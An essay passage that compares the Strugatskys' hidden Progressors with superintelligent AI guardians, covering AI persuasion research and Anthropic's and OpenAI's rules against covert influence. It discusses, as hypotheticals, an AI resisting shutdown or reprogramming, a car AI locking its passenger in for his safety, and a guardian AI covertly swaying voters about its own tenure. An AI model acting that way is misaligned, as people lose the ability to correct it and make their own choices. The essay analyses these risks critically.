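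Readers know about that pity because the Strugatskys tell them what Rumata is thinking. They can disapprove of what he does without wondering whether he wants the throne. Nobody will have that access to a superintelligence's thoughts. Growiec writes that even the people who build present AI models do not know the models' internal goals. Anyone judging such a system is therefore in Arata's place, facing a powerful stranger who says he means well. If the stranger hides, people cannot tell Athena from a protector god, because they would not see either one.

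Earth can also stop its agents, as it did with Tafnat and, too late, with Rumata. Growiec believes that a superintelligence would not let anyone switch it off or reprogram it, because surviving and keeping control would help it achieve almost any goal. His argument is about what a capable system would probably do, and its makers might find a way to build one that accepted correction. But the Institute does not face this problem, because its agents are weaker than the organization that sent them.

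If each of the Institute's 250 Progressors has an independent 1 per cent chance of going wrong, the Institute should expect an average of 2.5 failures, and the other Progressors can clean up after them. If 250 copies of one AI do the same work, with a 1 per cent chance of a flaw that all of them share, the expected number of failures is the same. But either none of the copies fails or they all do, and then no others are left to repair the damage.

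| Helper | Hidden from the people it helps? | Who can stop it? | What can those people learn about its aims? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Progressor | Yes | The Institute | Almost nothing, though the reader knows his thoughts |
| The Culture's agents | Yes, on secret missions | The Minds that sent them | Nothing, unless the Culture admits what it did |
| Tegmark's protector god | Yes | Nobody | Nothing |
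| An open superintelligent guardian | No | The people it governs, if it accepts dismissal | What it tells them and what they see it do |

A superintelligence might also be indifferent to people, rather than a Progressor or an enemy. People who argue about whether it would help or harm them may be assuming that it would care about them. Sergeev and Sergeeva discuss Lem's "Golem XIV", in which the Pentagon builds a supercomputer for military strategy and finds that it has no interest in strategy or power. It talks to a few scientists but remains detached from human affairs, and finally disappears. Most of the Ludens in "The Waves Extinguish the Wind" likewise lose interest in humanity once they have outgrown it.

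### Persuasion, and the rules that AI companies have written

The Strugatskys' helpers are poor at changing minds. Orlovsky dies shouting at a crowd that does not listen. Kornei has weeks to convince one teenager, who ends up threatening him with a home-made gun. Rumata fails to persuade Kondor, Arata or Budakh. To get results, the helpers fall back on gold, swords and secret operations. An AI, by contrast, might be able to steer people just by talking to them.

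There is already some evidence for this. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 models on 707 political issues with almost 77,000 participants. Special training raised the models' persuasiveness by up to 51 per cent, but the methods that made them more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

These systems are not superintelligent, and shifting someone's opinion on a political issue is a much smaller task than guiding a kingdom through five centuries. The results matter here because they weaken a natural test for telling help from manipulation, which is whether people agree to the help after discussing it. If a Progressor had talked Budakh into leaving Arkanar, Budakh would have consented. But if a helper could talk nearly anyone into nearly anything, people's consent would prove very little about whether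 the helper had manipulated them.

AI companies have written rules about secretly influencing people. In January 2026, Anthropic published a constitution describing the character and conduct it wants its model Claude to have. Under it, Claude should influence people only by legitimate means, such as evidence and sound argument, and not exploit their psychological weaknesses. If Claude would be uncomfortable telling someone how it was influencing them, it should take this as a sign that something has probably gone wrong. This is a milder version of Kant's publicity test that an AI can apply during a conversation.

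Anthropic also lets businesses give Claude another name and personality, but Claude may not deny being an AI to a person who sincerely wants to know, so it could not hide its nature from that person as a Progressor does in Arkanar. In February 2025, OpenAI added a comparable rule to its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. The rule forbids a model to steer users in pursuit of its own agenda, including by concealing relevant facts or by selective emphasis. A system that followed either company's rules could not secretly guide people for their own good, even on a small scale.

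Anthropic accepts that Claude might one day be right to think that some drastic independent action would do good, and that people might agree if they had the same evidence. It asks Claude to hold back anyway, because people don't have that evidence and should be able to trust Claude based on the evidence they do have. Don Kondor asked Rumata to hold back because he thought Rumata was probably mistaken, but Anthropic's argument would apply even if Rumata were right.

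Rumata also had rules, and he broke them when he went to the palace with his swords. A company can write down how it wants its model to behave, but only by testing the model can it learn how the model behaves under pressure.

A rule against having an agenda may also go too far. The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer tells a fable about this in *Ant aligned humans*, a chapter for a 2026 collection on the ethics of AI. His humans live among ants and devote themselves to the colonies' work. They spear an anteater and feel deeply satisfied. When the ants begin to die in large numbers for no obvious reason, the humans do not know what to do or whether it is their business, so they carry on with their tasks while the colonies collapse. Toivo would approve of their having no programme for the ants, but people with human intelligence could surely have tried to find out what was killing the ants.

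It should be possible to avoid both faults. The humans in the fable could investigate the deaths without planning the ants' next five centuries. An AI could warn people about an epidemic without being asked, and they could then check the warning and decide what to do.

### The case for an open guardian

Most of the objections so far concern a guardian that hides, but some people would welcome one that did not. The philosopher Mikhail Epstein, in *Artificial Intelligence vs. Natural Stupidity* (2026), thinks that humanity created AI just when it had proved incapable of organizing itself rationally, and he calls AI the force that will save human reason from itself. Arkanar shows why this idea appeals to readers. If human societies keep producing men like Reba, a ruler with better than human intelligence may be worth trying.

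A reader commenting on Goodreads under *Manny’s review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that a superintelligence would have no ego and no family or nation to favour, so it would try to do what was best for everyone and would listen to people who disagreed. The commenter admits that it might go mad and turn everyone into paperclips, but considers this the smaller risk. Another reader, Liedzeit, replies that a superintelligence cannot both run the world and set up a democracy, and that people who want a benevolent dictator should at least call it one.

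The lack of family and nation is a real advantage. It would have spared Arkanar the corruption that Rumata expected if Arata became king and rewarded his friends with land. But a ruler can do harm without favouring anyone. Ashkinazi unintentionally shows this with an example that one of his opponents invented. A man gets into a driverless car and gives an address near an opposition rally. The car predicts that the rally may end badly. To keep him safe, in strict accordance with Asimov's laws, it drives him out of town and keeps the doors locked until the rally is over.

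Ashkinazi jokes that the car could save petrol by locking the man in and staying where it was, or that a really careful system could lock everyone in their homes. He thinks such nightmares come from clever people who know too much human history. But the car in the story has no human vices such as greed or cruelty, and no interest in who wins the election. It values the man's safety, as he does, but gives it more weight. A more thorough protector would do something close to what Ashkinazi jokes about and lock everyone in their homes.

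The example also shows that an open guardian may be just as paternalistic as a hidden one, but the people under it know what they have to challenge. The man in the locked car knows who has stopped him and why, so he can object, sue the manufacturer or travel another way. A hidden guardian would have told him that the road was closed, and he would have gone home blaming the council.

Arguing with a guardian is of limited use if it can ignore the argument. The ruler Kant compares to a kind father also governs openly, but his subjects have no rights. The citizens of Banks's Culture live under open guardians too, and they seem content and are free to leave. But Banks, like the Strugatskys, could simply write his rulers as good. In the real world, people would want to be able to dismiss a guardian that turned out badly, or even a good one they no longer wanted.

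Defenders of the open guardian could accept this. People might appoint it for ten years, with narrow powers at first, and then vote on whether to keep it. This would answer Liedzeit, because a ruler that voters can dismiss is compatible with democracy. It would also let people try the help and then refuse any more of it, which nobody in Arkanar could do.

The guardian would have to accept defeat, which Growiec doubts any superintelligence would do. It would also be by far the most persuasive participant in the debate about its own future. Special training already makes AI systems more persuasive, so a superintelligence that campaigned honestly for another term might win whether or not it deserved to. The voters could ask it not to discuss the matter during the campaign, much as British civil servants have to be careful what they say before an election. But it could already have influenced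 them while answering their questions every day for the previous ten years.
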